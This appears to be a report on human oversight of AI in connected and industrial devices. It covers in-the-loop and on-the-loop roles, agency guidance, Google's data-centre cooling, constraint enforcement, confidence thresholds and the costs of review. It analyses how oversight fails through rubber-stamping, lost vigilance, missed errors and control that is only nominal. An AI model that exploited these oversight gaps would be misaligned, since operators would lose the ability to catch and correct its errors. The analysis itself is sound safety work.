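# Human-in-the-loop designs for AI-driven connected devices: where people are placed, whether they improve decisions, and what they cost

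## How connected devices decide, and the argument for keeping a person involved

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices that carry sensors, and often actuators, and exchange data over a network. An actuator is a part that changes the physical world on command, such as a valve, motor, lock or brake. The IoT has no generally accepted definition. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counted more than twenty professional and research groups that had tried to characterise the field. NIST's glossary entry for *IoT device* requires only one sensor or actuator and one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so it covers heart monitors, self-driving cars and the machines in a modern factory. IoT Analytics, a market research firm, put the number of connected devices at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, with enterprises accounting for 45% of the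 connections.

Many connected devices now supply data to AI models. *A Survey on Intelligent Internet of Things* (Aouedi, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes models used at every stage from the device that collects a reading to the person or service that uses it. Some models raise alarms or recommend repairs, while others adjust machinery directly. A wrong output can stop a pump or open the wrong valve, so designers and regulators often want a person to approve, check or overrule what the model proposes, an arrangement called a "human in the loop". What that person can achieve depends on how the device reaches its decisions.

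### One decision in six steps

A pump in a waterworks might have a vibration sensor on its bearing. *Networks of 'Things'* (Voas, 2016), a NIST publication, divides systems like this into five building blocks: sensors, aggregators (software that condenses many readings into few), communication channels, external utilities such as a cloud service or a laptop, and decision triggers. If we arrange these in the order a decision passes through them, and add the physical action and what follows it, we get six steps: sensing, transmission, inference, decision, actuation and learning.

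Sensing turns the vibration into numbers. Sensors can wear out, lose calibration, return flawed data or none at all, or return a correct reading that is already stale. Voas also says that when a reading falls outside its expected range and ignoring it would be inappropriate, the system may need a rule on whether control passes to a person or to a machine.

The readings travel over a channel to wherever the computing happens. Channels have delays and interruptions, and a failing channel can make a healthy sensor look broken. Software along the way may also average the readings, giving more weight to the sensors that engineers rely on most. Averaging loses information, so a short burst of vibration can disappear into an hourly mean without anyone further along knowing it happened.

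At the inference step, a model turns the data into an estimate. Aouedi and colleagues write the general form as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input data, θ is the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training), and y is the prediction. For the pump, x might be the last hour of vibration and temperature readings, and y might be a probability of 0.8 that the bearing is failing.

Voas's decision trigger converts a probability into a choice, usually through an if-then rule such as "if the probability exceeds 0.7, raise an alarm." The distinction between inference and decision matters for oversight because each has to be checked differently. An engineer who doubts the estimate has to look at the data and the model, but could accept the estimate and still think 0.7 is the wrong threshold.

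Actuation follows when the trigger's output goes to a motor or a valve, and the pump slows or stops. Many networks instead end with an alarm or a recommendation, and a technician does the physical work. Until actuation, an error exists only in the data, and someone can still correct it easily before it stops the flow of water.

The last step is learning from the outcome. A technician opens the bearing and records whether it was worn, and engineers use the record to adjust θ or the alarm threshold. Aouedi and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning, in which software learns without labelled examples by changing its behaviour according to the reward or penalty that follows each action. Either way, the outcome of one decision affects later ones, and a mistake in the technician's record can affect them too.

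Some of these steps can run on the device or close to it, which engineers call the edge, and others in the cloud, meaning a distant data centre. Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan (2025), in *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing*, find both in factories and give lower cost and easier scaling as reasons for spreading the work. Aouedi and colleagues point out that computing near the source of the data shortens the delay and uses less network capacity.

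Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes in plants, grids and buildings. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, describes how AI can be used at each level of these systems. At the lowest level, field devices produce the data. Local controllers just above them can run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state, in which it does little or no harm. Supervisory systems for a production line look for early signs of trouble and alert operators. Systems for the whole site use stored records to predict maintenance needs and make recommendations. Large language models are mostly used at a higher level, on the business network, where they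 work on exported data. The agencies hold that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The levels differ largely in how much time a person has to intervene. A local controller can act before any message reaches an operator's screen, while a maintenance recommendation can often wait for the morning shift.

### Trustworthiness and trust

The stated purpose of adding a person is usually to make the system trustworthy. People use "trustworthy" for both a quality of the system and a feeling about it.

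ISO/IEC's *Internet of Things (IoT)* (2024), an international technical specification, distinguishes trustworthiness from trust. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", and trust as how much confidence a user or other stakeholder has that the system will behave as intended. The supplier provides evidence of trustworthiness, and the stakeholder decides how far to trust the system based on that evidence, the supplier's claims and past dealings with the supplier. The Industrial Internet Consortium (2021), an industry body, instead defined trustworthiness as the "degree of confidence one has that the system performs as expected". Under that definition, a salesman could make a pump controller more trustworthy by persuading people to have confidence in it, even if the controller itself did not change. The ISO/IEC usage is better here because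 it separates how far a system deserves reliance from how far people rely on it.

Trustworthiness has parts. The ISO/IEC specification lists fifteen examples, of which five matter most for a device with a person attached.

- Safety means that nothing bad happens while the system runs, with physical harm to people and property as the main concern.
- Reliability means that the system performs its functions for a stated period under stated conditions.
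- Security means that protective measures work against actual or perceived threats, whether an attacker targets the system or a stray piece of malware reaches it by accident.
- Transparency, in the account of Ahangar and colleagues, means that the people concerned can understand and trace how the AI reached its output.
- Accountability means that someone bears responsibility when the system fails, and that those affected have some recourse.

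Improving one part can weaken another. A pump that never starts is safe but unreliable, and an operator who shuts a pump down at every doubtful alarm makes the plant safer but less reliable. According to the specification, components that are trustworthy on their own can still form an untrustworthy system. Even a good fault detector and a competent operator therefore need separate evidence that they work well together.

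### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The clearest early definitions come from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. One with a human on the loop can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. One with the human out of the loop can do both without any human input.

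The same scheme applies to valves and pumps, and the cases differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the system cannot complete the decision, the person is in the loop in the strict sense. If the valve closes anyway while someone watches and could have stopped it, that person is on the loop. If nobody was in a position to respond, the person is out of the loop. Human roles can be divided more finely, but these three are enough to state the argument.

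In practice, the term "human in the loop" is used much more loosely. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it to separate traditions that have since merged. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. Their working definition covers anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. By that definition, a contractor who labelled vibration recordings last spring is a human in the loop of a pump that stops itself today, even though the contractor cannot intervene when it stops.

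European usage differs. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI use "human in the loop" to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the guidelines consider often impossible or undesirable. Human Rights Watch had earlier used "on the loop" for a person who can intervene. A buyer therefore learns little from the label on a product. Even the stricter terms can mislead. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons with a human nominally on the loop as fully autonomous, because supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

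Industry currently says it prefers the closer form of control. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants described the human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to the human on the loop. One participant, discussing the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in each approach. People who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while people who watch for exceptions become less vigilant over time.

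### What nine security agencies advise

The guidance on operational technology is the most direct official statement on human involvement in AI-driven industrial devices. CISA published it on 3 December 2025 with the US National Security Agency and FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Compliance is voluntary.

The agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of the plant and the people around it. They say human-in-the-loop decisions have three benefits. Safety improves because operators supply context and make informed decisions. Reliability improves because people help detect and correct the AI's errors, and because staying involved keeps them in practice for an emergency. Trust increases because involving operators gives an organisation confidence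 in the system.

The agencies give no measurements for the items on this list. The first two concern whether the system is trustworthy, while the third concerns whether people trust it. That trust is welcome only if the first two are real. Otherwise it is dangerous, because operators would rely on the system without good reason.

Elsewhere in the same document, however, the agencies warn that where AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They recommend that owners limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and that a system which rewrites control logic should bring in a person at set points, such as when it reaches a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. They also warn that false alarms add to operators' mental load and distract them from other work, and that operators who rely heavily on the AI can miss whatever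 it misses and lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. So the operators whose context and judgement are supposed to protect the plant may be late, overloaded or out of practice when they are needed. The agencies also want failsafe mechanisms that return an AI-driven process to conventional automation or manual control.

Whether operators notice a problem depends on what they can see. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their operational systems. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and has an interest in the conclusion, but it is hard to dispute that operators cannot correct an action that no screen displays.

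### The argument in five premises

The agencies' list of benefits and their list of warnings are compatible, because the benefits hold only under conditions. Put as an argument, the case for a person in the loop has five premises:

1. The person stands at a point where the outcome can still change.
2. The cases that the machine gets wrong reach that person.
3. The person judges those cases better than the machine does.
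4. The person's answer comes in time.
5. The person can sustain the attention that the work demands.

The conclusion is that a system deserves more reliance with a person involved than without one, which is a claim about outcomes. A company may have other reasons to appoint an overseer, such as the EU AI Act's legal requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems, and those reasons can hold even where the argument fails.

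*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, supports much of the list. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have the control to do it. An operator notified after the pump has stopped may understand the fault and still have no control over the outcome. Gaube and colleagues call such arrangements an illusion of human control, in which the person carries the responsibility but lacks the power to prevent the harm. They include time and resources among the things an organisation has to provide.

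The person overseeing an AI needs a bigger advantage over it in some roles than in others. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and so only needs to do better than the AI would at that point. Error detection is harder, because the AI still gives an answer and the person has to notice that it is wrong. Synergy is the hardest, because the person has to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that the two together outperform either alone. A person who overrules the AI when it is right can fall short of synergy, and adds new errors.

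A person corrects an error only when every premise holds, so the overall correction rate can be much lower than the rate for any single premise. Suppose a person can change the outcome in 80% of the cases the machine gets wrong, 80% of those cases reach the person, the person judges 80% of these correctly, and 80% of the correct answers arrive in time. The person then corrects only 41% of the machine's errors (0.8⁴), and the net benefit is smaller if the person also spoils some correct outputs.

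The premises are also not independent of each other. Mitchell and colleagues revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. A better fault detector gives the operator fewer real faults to practise on, so improving the machine can make the operator less capable. Theirs is a position paper, mainly about software agents, but the mechanism they describe requires only a capable machine and a person with little to do, a combination found in many control rooms.

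Some of this is arithmetic, which a hypothetical plant can illustrate. The pump with the vibration sensor is one of 2,000 at the plant. A fault detector checks each pump once an hour, or 48,000 checks a day. One check in 4,000 is on a pump with a real fault, or an average of twelve a day, and for simplicity we treat each as a separate fault. The detector catches 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm on 0.5% of the checks on healthy pumps.

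Those seemingly low error rates apply to groups of very different sizes, since the plant makes 3,999 checks where no fault is present for every one where a fault is. The base rate is the share of all checks where a real fault is present, here one in 4,000. CISA and its partners urge operators to know how the false alarm rate compares with the base rate.

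## Where a person can be placed in the pipeline

The first premise of the argument is that the person is placed where they can still change the outcome. Almost everyone who works on a connected device can change some outcome, so the relevant one has to be specified. A contractor who labels vibration recordings may help save a pump next year, while an operator with a stop button can save one today without changing the model.

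People fill seven roles around connected devices. The roles differ in which of the six steps the person acts on and in what the device does if the person does nothing.

| Role | Step | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling training data | Learning | The model trains without those examples |
| Confirming an alert | Between decision and whoever receives the alert | The alert goes no further |
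| Approving an action | Between decision and actuation | The device does not act |
| Answering the machine's question | Inference or decision | The device waits or uses a default |
| Watching and overriding | Actuation | The device acts |
| Setting limits | Decision, in advance | The device acts within the limits it already has |
| Reviewing logs | Learning, after the event | The device carries on as before |

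### What each role can and cannot stop

Labelling means attaching the right answer to the examples from which a model learns. Gómez-Carmona, Casado-Mansilla and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, built a connected drink monitor for the workplace that recognises the gesture of drinking. Because a model trained on other people's movements may do badly with a new user, users can record and label examples of their own. Good labels prevent errors that the model would otherwise repeat, but labelling cannot stop an output already on its way to a valve, and wrong labels introduce new errors. People also tire of the work. The drink monitor was tested with only 12 participants in a supervised laboratory, but the paper cites an earlier experiment in which most participants eventually quit because of the time involved, the poor accuracy and the small reward.

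A person who confirms alerts checks the machine's finding before it reaches whoever will act on it, as technicians do with some ECG recordings before a doctor sees the report. *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (Ottun, 2025) describes a similar role in networks of devices, where a technique called AntiVenom flags irregularities in the devices' own performance readings for a person to review. These irregularities can be a sign that an attacker has corrupted the training data. Confirmation can stop false alarms, but it can't catch faults the detector misses, because those produce no alert. The detector at the hypothetical plant misses 5% of twelve faults a day, or about four a week.

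Approval lets the system act, whereas confirmation lets it pass on information that the recipient can still ignore. *Human - Artificial Intelligence Teaming for Automotive Applications* (Spyrou, Kappatos and Anagnostopoulou, 2024) gives the example of a connected car that receives queue lengths and vehicle speeds from units at the traffic lights and works out a better route. The driver can follow that route or choose another. Approval can stop a bad action before it does harm, but it cannot supply a good action that the machine failed to propose.

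A person can answer questions from the device, which determines when to ask and uses the reply to finish its own task. The drink monitor requests feedback on whether it detected a drink correctly, and some robotaxis send remote staff questions about the road. The replies can resolve cases the device flags as uncertain, but errors made with high confidence trigger no question. How well this role works therefore depends heavily on the rule for when to ask.

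A person can also watch a system that acts unless they override it. In an example from Spyrou and colleagues, the car controls the throttle and the driver can take over at any time. They call this person "on the loop", but they use the same term for someone who must give permission before the system acts. An override can stop an error only if the person can see it and react in time, so it is useless against a fault that does its damage in half a second or never appears on a display.

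A person who sets limits makes the judgement in advance. For example, an engineer might set a maximum pump speed, which software then enforces every time the controller makes a decision, even when no one is watching. The limit blocks any action outside it, however fast the machine works, but it does not prevent bad actions within it, such as running the pump at a permitted speed when the bearing is about to fail.

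Review happens after the device has acted, so it is too late to prevent the error or strain being reviewed. But it can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, and so prevent the next error. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, describe RT-PROFASY, a platform that combines data from sensors worn by workers with production data for managers to analyse later, and makes no automatic changes to the work. In another project they describe, researchers used recorded video to find the tasks that strained a worker most and gave those tasks to collaborative robots, which reduced ergonomic stress by 13%.

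The first premise therefore holds for the current case in five of the roles, provided that the person who overrides acts quickly enough. Labelling and reviewing can affect only later cases, so a company that relies on them alone may get a better model but has nobody to protect a particular patient, car or pump from a wrong decision.

### How older schemes divide the work

The engineer Thomas Sheridan called many of these jobs supervisory control. In his strict definition, a computer runs the control loop by itself, and one or more people program it from time to time and continually receive information from it. Sheridan (1992) listed five tasks for the supervisor: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Planning and teaching roughly correspond to setting limits, monitoring to watching, intervening to overriding, and learning to reviewing. This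 suited remote-controlled robots because time-critical feedback stayed at the robot, where delays were negligible. A slow link delayed the next instruction but did not destabilise the robot. For the same reason, a building manager can set limits for a cooling plant from another city.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a finer scale by dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For example, the pump's sensor and model might acquire and analyse all the information, while a technician decides whether to stop the pump and stops it by hand.

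Their scale for decisions has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. An absent operator therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. The scale describes one decision in progress, so it has no natural place for people who labelled the data or set the limits beforehand.

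Many of the systems covered in Nunes, Zhang and Sá Silva's (2015) early survey of human-in-the-loop applications for the IoT infer a person's state, intentions or behaviour from sensors and adjust themselves accordingly. In this sense, a heating system that lowers the temperature when it detects that someone has fallen asleep has a human in the loop, although the sleeper decides nothing. None of the seven roles covers the sleeper, because being measured is not a form of oversight.

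### What industrial systems do with people

Pereira and colleagues saw the same division between measuring workers and giving them a say. They searched 39 papers for systems that do both, but found no validated system that connects live sensing of workers, decisions about schedules and tasks, and workers' feedback on those decisions. Their survey used only open, peer-reviewed literature, so it did not cover companies' proprietary systems.

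Separate teams have built fatigue monitoring and real-time workflow control. One team used wearable sensors to predict fatigue in 43 manufacturing workers and displayed a continuous score on a dashboard, but had no mechanism for turning the score into an instruction that an operator or scheduler could act on. Another team built a controller that adjusts the workflow in real time and accepts human overrides, but its only inputs are the states of the machines and workpieces, so it cannot detect when the person expected to override it is exhausted.

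The survey also reports a gap between academic and industrial views of oversight, citing *Cyber-physical systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Clemmensen, Moghaddam and Nørbjerg, 2025). Clemmensen and colleagues reviewed 60 papers and checked the results in interviews with industry experts, finding some agreement and some "fundamental differences". According to Pereira and colleagues, the differences are between how the literature conceives of trust, oversight and control and how the experts experience them. Clemmensen and colleagues conclude that the literature needs further development before industry experts can use it effectively. The inclusion of a human operator in a published architecture is therefore weak evidence that anyone in a working plant does that job.

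SPATIAL, a proof of concept that Ottun developed with Huber Flores and others, lets experts monitor properties of a deployed model that bear on its trustworthiness, rather than its individual decisions. It measures these properties and displays them on a dashboard, with separate components for explanation, fairness and privacy. In one experiment, the researchers flipped some of the labels in a medical application's data, as an attacker might. Their measurements included accuracy and a comparison of explanations produced by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

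Of the seven roles, this is closest to watching and overriding, but it takes place at the inference step. For the pump, such a dashboard might show that the fault detector has been getting worse since the spring, which an operator handling one alarm at a time could easily miss. It would not show when the detector is wrong about the pump in front of the operator. A dashboard also cannot control a valve, so someone who sees a bad measurement needs the authority to withdraw the model or restrict what it controls.

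### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are a well-documented example of people's roles changing while the task stayed much the same. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some networks predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would stay within operating constraints. In a test at a live data centre, the system reduced the energy used for cooling by 40% and overhead, the energy that does not go to computing, by 15%.

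Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators vetted these recommendations and carried them out themselves. The operators said they had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. They also said that implementing its advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The operators therefore prompted the change because of their workload. Gamble and Gao do not report whether the operators' approvals were better or worse than the system's choices.

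In the system that followed, the AI takes a snapshot of the cooling plant every five minutes and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions in which it has low confidence, checks the best remaining ones against safety constraints defined by the operators, and sends its choice to the data centre. The local control system then checks that choice against its own constraints. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over. Because operators now set limits and override the AI instead of approving its actions, they have moved from in the loop to on the loop, as the first section defines those terms.

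An AI that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. An operator who had to approve each one would have little time for anything else, whereas a limit on the AI needs attention only when someone writes or revises it.

Gamble and Gao reported that the improvement grew from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months, measured as energy used per unit of cooling against the site's history. The ten-point difference from the 40% of 2016 cannot be attributed to the operators' approval, because the 40% came from a test at one data centre, the 30% was an average, and the company had deliberately confined the new system to a narrower operating range for safety. Google did not report a comparison of the two arrangements at the same site, so outsiders cannot tell from these accounts what the approvals contributed to savings or safety.

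The next published trials had a better design. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar system on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. They alternated daily between the AI and a rule-based controller for three months at each site, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the building managers' constraints about as well as the rule-based controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats these trials as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

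### How limits work, and where they fail

In the two trials, the AI had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Software can easily enforce a limit on actions by discarding any setting outside the permitted range, but enforcing a limit on a future temperature is harder because it depends on a prediction.

Luo and colleagues handled this by training several neural networks on the same data. For each possible action, the average of their predictions, μ, is the best estimate, and the spread between them, σ, indicates how uncertain it is. The AI kept an action only if

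μ + ασ ≤ u

where u is the limit and α sets how cautious to be. Suppose the water must stay at or below 8°C and α is 2. If the networks predict 7.5°C with a spread of 0.1, the sum is 7.7 and the action passes. If they predict the same 7.5°C with a spread of 0.4, the sum is 8.3 and the AI discards it. At each decision, the AI sampled 100,000 actions that satisfied the action constraints, filtered them in this way, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a similar allowance for uncertainty.

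Writing the constraints was harder than enforcing them. Managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but they struggled to list every constraint in advance and had never before needed to state them so exactly. Some combinations of action constraints left the AI with no permissible action. Some constraints on sensor readings were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too. Engineers and managers then had to work out together which constraints the plant needed.

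A person who moves from approving actions to setting limits can no longer use knowledge that they have never put into words. Limits also depend on accurate sensors. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted over time, and a cap of 8°C offers poor protection if the sensor reads a degree too low.

Limits would not have caught one of the errors the researchers found. The old controller had used many of the same settings throughout, so the model could predict energy use well from its other inputs. Its predictions often did not depend on the actions at all, which made it of little use for choosing between them. The researchers detected this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the prediction with what cooling experts would expect. Each action might have been within its limits and looked reasonable to an operator, so people had to examine the model itself to find the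 error.

### Who accepts the move

Most data center operators say they would not let an AI control their equipment, eight years after Google's operators did so. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked operators which decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI to make. Of those surveyed, 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Only 31% would let it control equipment settings, such as cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of equipment.

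This reluctance limits energy savings. In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Smolaks (2025) notes that AI that only advises cannot save as much energy as AI that acts, though it can help operators gain confidence. He expected operators to prefer advice in the short term. The amount of savings lost at a given site is uncertain. Google's 40% is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), but reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

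Many of the eighteen senior practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop. They worked in fields such as telecommunications, defence and banking, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent an industry. Because the study was also about generative AI in software engineering, their expectation only hints at where connected devices are heading. The study's more useful idea is that greater autonomy is not in itself an improvement. The researchers propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an organisation becomes trustworthy when the authority it gives AI fits its means of containing, tracing and overseeing the AI. Google's change fits that description, since the AI gained direct control only together with operator-defined limits, a second check on site and a way to return to conventional rules.

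### Two hard cases

An operator who must approve every change to a cooling plant is in the loop even in the strict sense, because no change takes effect without their approval. They also decide while the outcome can still change. But for an operator who has never refused a change, the plant would have behaved the same way, slightly sooner, if a script had approved every change automatically.

When an operator approves every proposal for a year, the machine may have proposed nothing that deserved refusal, or the operator may have stopped looking. The approval log is identical in both cases, but an estimate of the machine's error rate helps to distinguish them. If the machine makes a proposal every five minutes and 1% are bad, about 86 of its 8,640 proposals in thirty days will be bad, and an operator who was checking would have refused some of them. If nobody knows the error rate, the plant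 can disconnect the equipment, insert proposals it knows to be bad, and count how many the operator catches. The definition of the role should stay as it is because it describes a position. The later premises cover whether the person in that position adds anything.

An operator who may stop a pump at any time but sees no data about it is nominally on the loop, but their overrides are unrelated to whether the controller is wrong. If 10 of the controller's 1,000 actions are wrong and the operator blocks 100 at random, on average they stop one wrong action and 99 right ones. Spyrou and colleagues recognise the same problem in vehicles, where a person may have to override a decision without sufficient knowledge.

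For someone who watches the machine and can override it, the definition should also require information that differs depending on whether the machine is right or wrong. Without it, the person has no way to tell when to override. This information need not come from the device's sensors. An operator standing beside a pump might hear the bearing grinding while a faulty sensor shows normal readings. That operator is better placed to catch the error than a colleague in the control room who sees only the faulty readings the model used.

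A person can instead understand the problem but be unable to change the outcome, which Gaube and colleagues describe as the illusion of control. Pereira and colleagues observe that research on human-in-the-loop systems repeatedly confuses explaining a decision to workers with giving them the authority to accept, override or negotiate it. Even when a supplier builds explanations into its product, only the employer can give workers the right to stop the production line.

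## Choosing which cases reach a person

An operator with the authority to stop a pump can act only on the cases that reach the screen. The fault detector at the hypothetical plant makes 48,000 checks a day, far more than anyone can review, so a rule has to select the few that a person sees. The second premise of the argument is that this rule selects the cases the detector gets wrong. A detector that could identify exactly which of its fault-or-healthy verdicts were wrong could reverse them without a person. Practical rules therefore rely on a sign of likely error, such as low confidence, and miss the errors that lack that sign.

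### Chow's rule

The oldest of these rules is a confidence threshold, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on pattern recognition. A classifier with a reject option may decline to answer, and Chow's rule is to decline when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold.

The threshold comes from costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, and the model gives a pump a fault probability of p. Answering "healthy" is wrong with probability p, and answering "faulty" is wrong with probability 1 − p. Rejection is the cheapest choice when neither of those risks is below c, which gives a band:

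c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a rejection cost, c, of 0.2 as an example. At that value, the system answers "faulty" when the estimated probability of a fault, p, is above 0.8 and "healthy" when it is below 0.2, and passes everything in between to a person. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so the estimates need to be accurate mainly near 0.2 and 0.8.

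Many detectors on connected devices don't produce a probability. Ngo, Luo and Quek (2021), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Internet of Things in Hierarchical Edge Computing*, count a detection as confident if at least one reading is far more unusual than the alarm threshold requires, or if more than a set share of the readings, such as 5%, are anomalous. Such a rule takes little computation, so it suits a small device, but someone has to convert its output into a probability before anyone can weigh it against the cost of a breakdown.

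### What a review is worth for one pump

The simple band treats both kinds of error as equally costly, which is wrong for most machinery. Suppose that for one pump a missed fault costs 10,000, a needless shutdown costs 500 and a review costs 20. Stopping a pump that really is faulty counts as zero, because somebody would have had to stop it anyway. The expected costs are then:

- leave it running: 10,000p
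- shut it down: 500(1 − p)
- ask a perfect reviewer: 20

Review is cheaper than leaving the pump running when 20 < 10,000p, which means the chance of a fault, p, is above 0.2%. It is cheaper than shutting the pump down when 20 < 500(1 − p), which means p is below 96%. A perfect reviewer is therefore worth asking when the chance of a fault is between 0.2% and 96%.

Now suppose the reviewer errs 10% of the time in both directions, clearing one faulty pump in ten and stopping one healthy pump in ten. The expected cost of a review becomes

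20 + 0.1 × 10,000p + 0.1 × 500(1 − p) = 70 + 950p

Comparing this with the two alternatives gives the new band:

- 70 + 950p < 10,000p, so p > 70/9,050, or about 0.8%
- 70 + 950p < 500 − 500p, so p < 430/1,450, or about 30%

| Fault probability | Leave running | Shut down | Perfect review | Review with 10% errors | Cheapest with the fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 20 | 71 | Leave running |
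| 0.5% | 50 | 498 | 20 | 75 | Leave running |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 20 | 80 | Review |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 20 | 118 | Review |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 20 | 545 | Shut down |
| 80% | 8,000 | 100 | 20 | 830 | Shut down |

The upper edge falls so far because the reviewer clears some faulty pumps. At even odds of a fault, the reviewer clears a faulty pump in 5% of cases. Averaged over all cases, these errors cost 500, twice as much as stopping the pump without a review. Unless its reviewers are much better than this, the plant should shut down the pump in the first section, which has a fault probability of 0.8, without asking anyone.

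Review saves the most when the machine's two options have the same expected cost, at p = 500/10,500, or 4.8%. There the fallible reviewer cuts the expected cost from 476 to 115. The range of p where review is worthwhile narrows as reviewers get worse and vanishes at an error rate of about 48%, so at these costs even a poor reviewer is worth asking about some pumps. The calculation assumes a given error rate that is the same for easy and hard cases, whereas the experiments in the next section measure it. It also assumes that a review still costs 20 when the queue is long.

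The right band varies by plant. If a spare pump cuts the cost of a missed fault to 1,000, a perfect reviewer is worth asking only when the chance of a fault is above 2%. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and says a system is badly built if its owner cannot reset it when the stakes change.

*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) reports a similar calculation for a simulated oilfield site with 15 instruments. When a reading looked wrong, the model gave probabilities for four explanations: normal operation, a failing instrument, weather, and an attacker altering the data. The software then compared the expected costs of five actions, one of which was to ask an analyst. Acting on the most probable explanation cost an average of 8.80 units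 per episode, because the model initially mistook most attacks for something harmless. Treating every alarm as an attack cost 4.28. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost brought the average to 3.74 when the software could not ask an analyst and 3.18 when it could.

Some version of the cost-based rule had the lowest cost in all 144 tested combinations of costs and conditions, including those where analysts resolved only half of the attacks. But the researchers chose the costs themselves and used no field data. The rule also sent 55% of the abnormal episodes to an analyst.

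### Two systems of nearly equal accuracy

A threshold is only as good as the confidence figures it cuts. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured what poor figures cost in human work. READY is a method, developed mainly at the company Scale AI, for finding how much review an AI system needs before it meets a reliability target. The researchers had 16 systems answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and state their confidence in each answer. A threshold then accepted the confident answers and sent the rest to review. If s is the share accepted, a the accuracy of the accepted answers and h the reviewers' success rate, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

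R = s·a + (1 − s)·h

The threshold was set on half the cases and tested on the other half. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to set the threshold, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the models to qualify at the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

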